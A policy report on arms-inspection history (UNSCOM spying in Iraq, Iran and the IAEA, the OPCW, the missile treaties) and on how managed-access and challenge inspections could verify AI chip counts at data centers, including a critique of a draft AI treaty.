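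An attacker could also alter the stored weights, but would need an account, a network connection or direct access to the storage. A cryptographic commitment to the finished model would expose any later change, and developers might have to make such commitments for inspectors anyway. Commitments are less useful during training, when the weights are supposed to keep changing. To recover from tampering at that stage, developers would depend on older checkpoints, and they might not know how far back to go to find an unaltered one.

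Even without sabotage, suspicion of it could ruin an inspection program. At 48 failures a day, about 144 pieces of hardware would fail during a three-day visit to that cluster. An owner who wanted to end the inspections could blame the inspectors for some of these failures, and honest inspectors would have trouble proving their innocence. Both sides would be better off if they agreed on the normal failure rate before the first visit and filmed everything the inspectors touched.

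## Have arms inspections been used for spying?

Arms inspections have been used for spying at least once. In January 1999, US officials confirmed that the United States had kept intelligence gathered through United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, after denying it until the day before. Iran makes a similar accusation against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, but the documents Iran has published prove very little. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases for years without a comparable scandal.

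The evidence varies widely in quality. Some episodes are documented in records or equipment that outsiders can examine. In others, the responsible government has admitted what it did, or someone has made an allegation that the accused deny. Denials deserve little weight by themselves, because a government that had used inspections to spy would probably deny it too.

### Listening to Saddam's guards

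After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid much of its weapons work, so the inspectors needed help from intelligence services. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, wrote in a 2002 report for the Carnegie Endowment that more than 30 governments supplied information, though fewer than five did so regularly.

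UNSCOM also began to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. The most detailed account is a Washington Post article of January 8, 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry around Iraq. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. The inspectors recorded the forces' coded radio traffic, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted it. Some messages warned weapons facilities that inspectors were on their way, or told them to hide things. Decoding took too long to help during a visit, but it taught UNSCOM how the concealment worked. According to Time, 99% of the conversations the British were working through were useless.

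In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. Inspectors would have been in danger if the Iraqis had found them carrying scanners, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, arranged for automatic receivers to replace the scanners. The receivers followed the frequencies that interested the NSA and relayed the signals through a nearby country to NSA headquarters in Maryland. Only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy saw the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA withheld parts of its own, including material that might help to destabilize Saddam's government. UNSCOM could not tell what it was missing, and its officials became so suspicious that the Americans once let them inspect the raw material.

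The US government admitted the core of this allegation. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed installing the equipment, said UNSCOM had asked for it, and blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its leader. Officials called the extra intelligence a bonus that turned out to have little value. A day earlier, RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) had quoted Butler as saying "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" and reported American denials of any misuse.

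Ekeus was less forgiving than the officials. He wrote in 2002 that "clumsy efforts" to use the listening system for "extracurricular" purposes had harmed UNSCOM's credibility and gained the perpetrator nothing. In The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*, he accuses the United States and other powers of using the inspections for purposes that included tracking Saddam's movements. Ekeus had approved the first scanners, so he had a reason to blame others for what followed. But he knew the operation firsthand, and he had often criticized Iraq.

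A more serious claim is that the United States spied through equipment that UNSCOM did not know about. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Washington Post reported in March 1999, citing unnamed American officials, that American technicians had hidden antennas in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledges that the United States gathered intelligence but refuses to say whether it did so without UNSCOM's knowledge. Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation, but their denials don't rule it out, since the technicians could have hidden it from them.

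This claim remains an allegation, but AI developers should study it more closely than the others, because the cameras had a legitimate purpose and needed a way to send their pictures.

The evidence that inspections helped the United States choose bombing targets is weaker. Newspapers, citing sources in Annan's office, reported that information about Saddam's security services had helped the United States aim its air strikes of December 1998. This is plausible, because the eavesdropping had identified the units that protected him and the frequencies they used. But the officials who confirmed the eavesdropping played down its military value, and Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, found it unclear whether the operation was meant to topple the government.

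Early press reports also disagreed about who did the spying. An article published by the Federation of American Scientists (1999) points out that the New York Times described a single CIA spy setting up one device, while Time described several military intelligence operatives planting bugs around Baghdad throughout 1998. The Wall Street Journal described an NSA device and a series of other operations. The reporters probably relied on officials who each knew, or wanted to reveal, only part of the story.

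### What the spying cost

Iraq banned inspections on August 5, 1998 and monitoring on October 31, and the inspectors left just before the December strikes. The newspaper reports of January 1999 came too late to cause this breakdown, although Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of working for American intelligence. The reports did make it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term. Joseph Cirincione, writing in the same Carnegie Endowment report as Ekeus, thinks the reported espionage made UNSCOM lose the Security Council's support and hastened its end. The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new body, which Iraq refused to admit until 2002.

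The absence of inspectors also hurt the United States. Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Inspectors on the ground might have given them better evidence.

It is hard to reform an inspectorate so that this cannot happen again. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN staff wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. Ekeus, by contrast, wanted the inspectorate's head of intelligence to come from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, because American agencies trusted those countries' services and would share more. An inspectorate that receives secrets also has to give some back because, as Ekeus wrote, agencies expect to hear whether their information was useful and cannot judge their sources otherwise.

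Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear sites. An AI inspectorate would also rely partly on such tips if it looked for undeclared clusters. It would not need them to count the chips at a declared data center, because the inspectors would already know where to go.

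### Was Saddam afraid of weapons inspectors or of spies?

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues in a 2018 study, which Coe and Vaynman draw on, that Saddam obstructed inspections mainly to protect himself. Nearly all the visits Iraq blocked involved his palaces, his security office or similar places. In recordings American forces captured in 2003, he and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, which would mean Saddam was right about the danger.

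The pattern of blocked visits is good evidence for Koblentz's view, because a government hiding weapons would have had no special reason to hide them where its leader slept. It is not conclusive, since the security office had also been in charge of concealing weapons. Koblentz rejects a different theory, popular after the invasion, that Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe he still had weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on the captured Iraqi records, finds no new evidence for that theory.

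The chapter puts more weight on economic sanctions. By the end of 1995, Iraqi leaders had concluded that the United States would never let the UN lift them. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said publicly that giving up the weapons would not be enough to end the sanctions, and in 1998 Congress made it US policy to overthrow Saddam. According to the chapter, fear for the regime also mattered, but mostly in the later 1990s and especially after 1998.

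These explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. If admitting inspectors would bring no sanctions relief, even a small risk to Saddam's life was a good reason to keep them out. A larger reward might have persuaded him to take more risk. Similarly, an AI developer is more likely to accept some risk from inspections if it gets something valuable in return, such as reliable evidence that its rivals are also holding back.

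American officials could not easily tell whether Iraq was secretive out of fear or because it still had banned weapons. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law fled abroad and began to reveal details of the old weapons programs. Iraq responded by handing over boxes of documents that it had been hiding. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to disclose the truth, but at the time the new information made Iraq seem even better at deception.

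### Iran and the atomic agency

Iran's dispute with the IAEA became much worse in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Just before the first strikes on June 13, Iranian media published documents that Iran had supposedly stolen from Israel. In Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, Iranian sources claim that the documents prove "complete coordination" between Israel and the agency, and that Iran's confidential letters to the agency reached Israel.

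The documents do not support such a large claim. One was an Israeli request to meet Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025). It is normal for a member state's ambassador to make such a request. Another document appears to be a plan for a panel discussion at an American university. The Jerusalem Post adds that some were publicly available records about Grossi's visits. Both outlets are Israeli, but anyone can compare their descriptions with what Iran published.

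In four official letters of complaint sent during the war and collected in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the head of Iran's nuclear program, Mohammad Eslami, accuses Grossi of ignoring Israeli threats, failing to condemn the attacks and so becoming an accomplice. He does not accuse Grossi of leaking inspection data. If Iran had good evidence of a leak, these letters would have been an obvious place to mention it.

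The accusation of leaking returned in July, when an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament claimed that Grossi had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists and that inspectors had spied on the sites (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). The charge about the names is the gravest, because scientists were among the targets of the Israeli attack. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that Iran's intelligence minister later alleged that Israel had spied on the agency itself and had collected photographs and personal details of Grossi's family. If so, Israel might have obtained Iranian secrets without any help from Grossi, and Iran would have been no safer.

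The IAEA answered the charge of indifference in a statement about the strikes, which quoted Grossi as saying that he had warned repeatedly, before and during the conflict, that nuclear facilities should never be attacked. The statement added that inspectors had last verified Iran's stock of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium a few days before the bombing. Inspectors therefore had recent knowledge of the stock when the strikes began, but this does not show that they shared that information with Israel.

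Israel may not have needed a leak, because the agency sends confidential reports on Iran to its member states, which include Israel and the United States. A state can receive militarily useful information through an inspectorate's normal procedures, even if all its staff are honest. An AI inspectorate that shared only its findings would avoid much of this danger.

In early July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the dispute continues. In June 2026 Grossi said that inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief*, 2026), but six days later Iran said access was still "blocked" (Europa Press, *Irán asegura que el acceso a instalaciones nucleares para la OIEA sigue*, 2026). In September Iran called the agency's demand for routine inspections "irrational" while attacks continued (state broadcaster Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections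 ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). On November 19 its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the interruption confused the victim with the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

Iran's refusal could make sense even if nobody at the agency ever leaked anything. To verify the uranium now, inspectors would have to learn where it is, and the governments that bombed the old sites also want that information. Iran might also be refusing because it wants to build a weapon in secret, and outsiders again have trouble telling these motives apart.

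### Attacks on the inspectors

Inspectors can also be spied on. Iraq bugged UNSCOM's rooms, according to the Carnegie Endowment report. In June 2025, IAEA director Grossi accused Iran of having secretly obtained and analyzed confidential agency documents some years earlier. The agency says it has "conclusive evidence" of this, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). A state under inspection has a motive to spy on inspectors, because knowing what they suspect would help it prepare for their next visit.

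The best-documented attempt targeted the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical weapons stocks and chemical plants. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague. They had parked a rented car beside the organization's headquarters with equipment in the trunk for breaking into its Wi-Fi network. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The Dutch expelled the men and later published photographs of their equipment and passports. Russia denied any wrongdoing and called the visit routine.

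This attack shows that a state may find an inspectorate's office in a foreign city easier to attack than the guarded sites its inspectors visit. The Dutch interrupted it, so it is not evidence that Russia obtained anything that day. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each of five AI developers has a 2% chance of losing its compute records to a spy in a given year. If all five send copies to an inspectorate that has a separate 5% chance of a breach, the risk to each developer rises to about 7%, and a single breach at the inspectorate would expose all five.

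### Decades of quieter inspections

Inspections under four arms treaties have caused no scandal like the one in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other under the INF Treaty from 1988, under the START treaty on long-range missiles from the mid-1990s, and under its successor, New START, from 2011. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year under New START. The OPCW has inspected members of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997.

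| Inspections | Who inspects | Who opens up | What inspectors look for | Pressure on the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | UN body, partly with experts on loan from governments | Iraq only | Anything Iraq might be hiding | Sanctions, air strikes, attempts to overthrow the government |
| Iran | International staff | Iran, but not Israel | Nuclear material and undeclared work | Sanctions, air strikes |
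| INF, START, New START | Officials of the rival state | Both sides | Mostly declared missiles, launchers and warheads | Loss of its own visits if it refuses |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International staff | All members | Mostly declared stocks and chemical plants | Mainly diplomatic |

Because American and Soviet inspections were reciprocal, each side had a reason not to use them for spying. If American inspectors had planted a listening device at a Soviet base, the Soviet Union could have closed its bases to them, and the United States would have lost inspections it valued. Inspections in Iraq lacked this restraint because Iraq had no inspectors in the United States.

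The missile inspectors also had a simpler job. Baker writes that their visits mostly involved simple measurement, such as checking numbers and types against a declaration. Inspectors can count warheads on a missile without intercepting military communications. UNSCOM, by contrast, was trying to find out how Iraq's security services hid things, and inspecting for that purpose was almost the same as spying.

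The nationality of the inspectors probably matters less than it seems. When American inspectors visited a Soviet missile base, their hosts knew which government they worked for and could prepare for each visit on the assumption that some were spies. In Iraq, agents of several countries worked under the UN flag. But the OPCW also uses international staff and has had no comparable affair, so international inspectors do not inevitably become a cover for one government.

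Hostility toward the host may matter most, because a state that hopes to overthrow a government can use almost anything it learns about that government's defenses. Nobody has proved that inspectors spied in Iran, yet cooperation collapsed after the bombing. Threats and attacks can apparently ruin an inspection program even without a spying scandal. But there are too few cases to say how much each factor contributed, especially since Iraq differed from the missile treaties on every factor.

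Even reciprocal inspections are vulnerable when relations get worse. Visits under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. President Putin complained then that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases just after Ukrainian drones had attacked some of them, with what he said was NATO's help. American inspectors had visited Russian bases for years, and he did not accuse them of spying, but his argument was much the same as Iran's.

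The lack of known spying scandals under these treaties is also weak evidence that inspectors didn't spy, because successful spying usually stays secret. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, but he counts violations that inspectors missed, not secrets they stole. The public learned about the Iraqi operation after Ritter had resigned in anger and several newspapers had investigated, and even then the Washington Post withheld details for months at the request of US officials. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that inspectors under some treaty secretly collected forbidden intelligence, and that such an operation would have a 30% chance of becoming public. Hearing of no scandal should then lower the observer's estimate only to about 41%.

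The chemical weapons treaty lets members request challenge inspections, but none did in its first 25 years. Its good record therefore comes mostly from routine visits to declared places, and is weak evidence of how a surprise search of a secret site would go.

The superpowers' later decisions are better evidence. Each had a counterintelligence service watching the visitors, and each could see how much harm the inspections were doing. After several years of INF inspections, both accepted inspections of their more important long-range missiles under START, and later under New START. They may have caught some spies, but they evidently thought the harm was tolerable.

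The Soviet experience also suggests that a host may exaggerate its security objections. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders came to believe their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. An AI developer could likewise cite the danger of spying to hide poor safety practices.

An AI agreement between the United States and China could probably be reciprocal, like the missile treaties, since each country has data centers the other would like to see. It would be easier to keep the inspectors' task narrow if the agreement capped chips than if it banned certain research. A research ban would make their work more like UNSCOM's.

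## How would managed access work at a data center?

Managed access would work fairly well at a data center if inspectors only had to count chips. The owner could cover its screens and network equipment and still let the inspectors compare the machines with its site declaration. Managed access would work badly if the inspectors had to find out what the chips had computed, because that evidence is secret, digital and easy to delete.

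The most detailed rules come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a military base or a factory that makes no chemicals. The negotiators therefore needed rules that would let inspectors find a hidden weapons plant without learning the host's other secrets.

### From request to entry

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the rules for challenge inspections (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). A member that suspects a violation tells the OPCW which state and what kind of site it wants inspected, and what it suspects. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel. The OPCW's director-general picks the team, which cannot include citizens of the accusing or the accused state. The accuser may send an observer,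 who gets only the access the host grants.

The accuser also draws the requested perimeter, a line on a map around the area it wants searched. The line must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host can accept this line or propose another that encloses the whole requested area. If the two sides can't agree, the host's line eventually becomes final, but the host must still give the inspectors access inside the requested perimeter.

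| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry, such as an airport |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry |
| Host accepts the perimeter or proposes another | Within 24 hours of that arrival |
| Team reaches the perimeter | Within 36 hours of that arrival |
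| Host's alternative perimeter becomes final | 72 hours after the team reaches the site, if there is still no agreement |
| Team gets access inside the requested perimeter | Within 108 hours of arrival at the point of entry |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours at most, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| Team submits a preliminary report | Within 72 hours of returning to its office |

If the host gets the minimum notice and uses all the time allowed, inspectors enter 120 hours, or five days, after the host learns the location. Access is faster at facilities the host has already declared. Inspectors must reach the perimeter of a declared chemical plant within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before they enter can last at most three hours. Adding the minimum notice brings the total to 39 hours.

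During this time the host might try to move evidence out. The host has to record departing vehicles until the inspectors reach the perimeter and take over. The inspectors can photograph the traffic and look inside vehicles on a managed-access basis, but they may not search people or private cars on their way out. Two gaps would matter at a data center. With the minimum notice, the host doesn't have to start recording departing trucks until 24 hours have passed, and an employee can walk out at any time with a drive full of records in a pocket.

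The inspectors and the host then negotiate what the team will see. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and turn off instruments that show data. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It may also insist on random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms and see only those.

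In return, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may limit access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. The treaty does not say how much a host can cover before it counts as refusing access. The inspectors' report must assess how far the host cooperated, and the other members must decide how to interpret that assessment.

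### The atomic agency's version

The IAEA can send inspectors at shorter notice, and no state has to accuse another first. Its board approved a model text called the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must give inspectors "complementary access" to look for undeclared nuclear material, normally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if the inspectors are already at the site. The host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still rule out undeclared material. Inspectors may also interview the operators, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

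The IAEA needed this power because its earlier inspections focused on declared facilities. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that this approach contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s. An AI inspectorate would have good reason to copy the IAEA's notice periods. It would also benefit from making such visits routine, because a routine visit does not require one government to accuse another of cheating.

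Both bodies have confidentiality rules. The chemical treaty has a Confidentiality Annex with the same legal force as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Under Part X, challenge inspectors may not seek or record clearly irrelevant information, or keep irrelevant material they collected by accident. The host receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW not to circulate unrelated secrets. The OPCW decides, so the host can't use this right to remove evidence of a violation.

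The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and Scher and colleagues say the agency's staff face criminal penalties for leaks. But OPCW inspectors have diplomatic immunity, according to the NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. If AI inspectors had the same immunity, a developer whose secrets leaked would depend on the inspectorate or the inspector's home country to act.

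### A power that nobody has used

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). When members were worried about chemical weapons, they asked for less formal missions instead, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

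Syria is evidence that the threat of inspection does not deter everyone from cheating. In April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, killing about 43 people. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines how a state could have requested a challenge inspection and calls the procedure "uncharted territory." Some states may have held back because the less formal missions were easier to arrange. Another reason, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), is that states tend not to use challenge rights when the suspect has a powerful ally.

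Under one proposal, unusual readings from compute monitoring would automatically trigger AI inspections. This would help with the diplomatic problem, because no government would have to make the accusation. However, a cheater who knew the threshold for an inspection could try to stay just below it, and a threshold low enough to catch careful cheaters would also send inspectors to many honest sites.

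So far, governments have only practiced for challenge inspections. According to a Conference on Disarmament document list, Spain submitted a report on a trial challenge inspection in June 1992, while negotiators were still working on the treaty. The OPCW says 13 inspectors trained on complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025. Such exercises can reveal faulty equipment and unclear procedures, but a cooperative host has no reason to delay the team or cover the evidence.

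Some OPCW members have not made even simple preparations for inspections. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW which points of entry inspectors should use, and 20 had provided no usable visa information. A rule allowing inspections on 12 hours' notice is of little use if an inspector has to wait a week for a visa. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by requiring governments to issue the visas before the treaty takes effect.

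Developers could also hold trial inspections before any treaty exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting these trials to randomly chosen chips or racks, where inspectors would check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring. The paper notes that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. A few trials with volunteers would show AI developers how much inspections would put their own trade secrets at risk.

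### An invented visit

Suppose a treaty caps the number of chips each country may own. A developer has declared a data center with 700 racks of 72 chips each, or 50,400 chips. Inspectors must check that the data center contains the declared chips and no others. They don't need to know which models the chips run, who the customers are or how the chips connect to each other.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar visit for enforcing American export controls. The company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the employees who will escort the visitors. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips and take photographs. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a confidential inventory, modeled on nuclear ones, that also covers memory, storage, network hardware and cooling. To count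 chips, the inspectors would need only a list of each chip's type, serial number and rack, and the owner can keep most of that list to itself until the inspectors choose which racks to check.

| Step | What it protects | What a cheater might still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments approve a list of inspectors long before the visit | Keeps out known intelligence officers | Fakes that only a rejected expert would have spotted |
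| The owner declares its total and hands over a cryptographic commitment to the full chip list | Most serial numbers and the site's layout | Chips it never listed |
| The owner stops moving hardware and inspectors watch the exits | Staff and visitors can still come and go | Chips that left before the freeze |
| Two escorts stay with every inspector | Offices, storage systems and guard posts | Anything away from the agreed route |
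| Inspectors bring two identical sets of approved devices, and the owner takes one apart | Reduces the risk of hidden recorders and radios | Fakes too good for such simple tools |
| The owner covers screens, cable labels and network equipment | Customers, jobs and the way chips connect | Chips behind the covers |
| Inspectors draw racks by lot | The contents of most racks | A small number of missing or fake racks |
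| Notes stay in sealed bags until both sides have reviewed them | Unrelated details on paper or in photographs | Evidence that the owner persuades the other side to leave out |

The inspecting party should bring two sets of tools. The owner should choose one set to take apart, and should keep the other after the visit so that its memory never leaves the site. If the inspecting party had put a recorder in only one set, the owner would still have a 50% chance of missing it, so the tools should be as simple as possible, such as a flashlight, a tape measure and a camera without a radio.

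To check that the declared chips are there, the inspectors might pick 60 of the 700 racks at random. The owner would open those racks and reveal the matching entries in its list. If 35 racks were missing or fake, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only seven racks were missing or fake, which would account for about 500 chips, the chance would fall to about 47%.

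Inspectors who only read serial numbers can be deceived. American prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had left. Cameras allegedly filmed people using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies, which allegedly later fooled US Commerce Department auditors. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They recommend checking the escorts' identities and making sure that the equipment works. A stronger test is to have each chip prove its identity by answering a challenge with its built-in cryptographic key.

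This test conflicts with the chemical treaty's rule that a host may log off its computers, which exists because computers are usually incidental to the investigation. At a data center, the inspectors came to examine the computers, and a covered, logged-off server looks much like a dummy. The owner could instead move its work off the selected racks, clear their memory and switch the chips back on for the test. If 60 racks were out of service for two hours each, the site would lose 8,640 chip-hours, or about 0.2% of its capacity over an 84-hour visit. Taking racks out of a large training run could cause more disruption, so the inspectors might have to wait for the next checkpoint.

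An honest owner's site would also have some mismatches. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the hypothetical site would replace about 227 chips a year, and a 90-day-old list would have about 56 wrong entries. About five of those would be in the sample of 60 racks. The owner could explain them by keeping the broken chips to show inspectors. Otherwise, a cheater could claim that any missing chip had failed.

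Inspectors can't find undeclared chips by sampling from the declared list, so they also have to look in places where the declaration shows no chips. Suppose the building has 40 closed rooms outside the computing halls, and the owner has hidden servers in two of them. If random selective access lets the inspectors open only ten rooms, they have a 44% chance of choosing at least one of the two. Looking into all 40 from the doorway would be a much better check, and might reveal less sensitive information than a thorough search of ten.

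The room that stores the model weights would be the hardest to open to inspectors. The owner could cover the equipment, let an inspector stand in the doorway, and then uncover a few cabinets chosen by the inspector. The owner could also meter the room's power supply to show that no large cluster was running there, though the meter would not detect chips that were switched off.

Before the inspectors leave, both sides would have to agree on what the inspectors can take with them. Avellar and Grunewald want auditors to upload photographs with times and locations to a government database. That makes sense for a regulator checking its own exporters, but the same practice would give a foreign rival an archive of photographs of the computing halls. In the hypothetical visit, the owner's staff take the photographs that the inspectors ask for, and both sides crop out the background. The inspectors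 write their notes on numbered pages, which stay overnight in a safe with two locks.

On the last day, both sides read every page of the inspectors' notes. The inspectors take the pages both sides agree on. Disputed pages go into an envelope that both sides seal, and the treaty body decides what happens to them. Without that last rule, an owner could withhold evidence of a violation by objecting to the page that recorded it. Inspectors can still remember what they saw, so covering sensitive equipment beforehand matters more than checking their notes afterward.

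### Where the chemical model fails

The chemical treaty's timetable suits objects that are hard to remove. Its inspectors can take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water at the perimeter, which may still contain chemical traces after the host has cleaned up. Emptying the hypothetical site of AI chips would also be fairly slow, taking 70 truckloads if each truck carried ten racks. But seven trucks could remove about 5,000 undeclared chips during the 24 hours when nobody has to record departures. A data-center treaty should therefore require the owner to record vehicles at its loading docks continuously, so that the record exists before any accusation.

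A host can delete digital records in minutes. It would have plenty of time to delete a log with 39 hours' notice, or even with the IAEA's two hours, so shorter notice can't solve this problem. The owner would have to safeguard the records before anyone asked for them, for example by filing a cryptographic commitment every hour, which would expose a later deletion but could not restore the file.

Counting chips also does not show what they have computed. All 50,400 chips could be in the right racks even if they had been used for a forbidden training run throughout the previous month. A chemical inspector can test a sample only for listed chemicals, so the host can safely restrict the analysis. AI inspectors have no comparable list, so to tell forbidden work from permitted work on the same chips, they would need the code, data or job records that managed access is supposed to protect. Equipment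 that reported only a yes or no might let them check without seeing this material, if both sides could trust it.

A successful visit also provides no evidence about other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements and find challenge inspections in most of them. But a government can't challenge a site without some idea of where it is. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before other parts of enforcement do, as developers need fewer chips to break the rules.

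### A draft treaty for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has included challenge inspections in a draft treaty. In the later version, by Scher and colleagues, the host would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the request, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Searching people would close a gap in chemical plant inspections, which lets an employee leave with a drive in a pocket, although the employee could still erase the drive. Each country would receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The limit would protect countries from harassment, but a country that had received all 20 by October would face no more until January, even if it was cheating.

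The approval rule for inspections is a more serious weakness. The treaty's Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so each could veto inspections on its own territory. The earlier version, *Article X* on the If Anyone Builds It website, required only a majority, but on a council of two that still means both members. The chemical treaty's Article IX is much better because it lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours.

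The later draft also contradicts itself on confidentiality. Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the treaty's technical body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. An inspected party could therefore rely only on the discretion of individual inspectors to keep sensitive details from its main rival, which would be entitled to see anything that reached the technical body's files. A safer draft would let the technical body share its findings but withhold the underlying notes, as the OPCW does with the detailed information from a challenge inspection.

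Another article in the draft bars inspectors who review training runs from taking storage devices or data out of the building. The same rule would suit challenge inspections. The draft also allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities such as military data centers. Scher and colleagues concede that parties might see this as unfair.

### Who should inspect?

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used it to study 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two parties, 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) relied on the parties' own inspectors. In agreements among three or more parties, 53% did, and the rest used a body created by the treaty or an existing outside organization.

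This suggests that the United States and China would probably inspect each other if they made a deal by themselves. The evidence is limited, though, because the 58 are mechanisms, not separate treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia signed several detailed treaties with each other, so many of the 58 probably reflect the habits of the same two governments.

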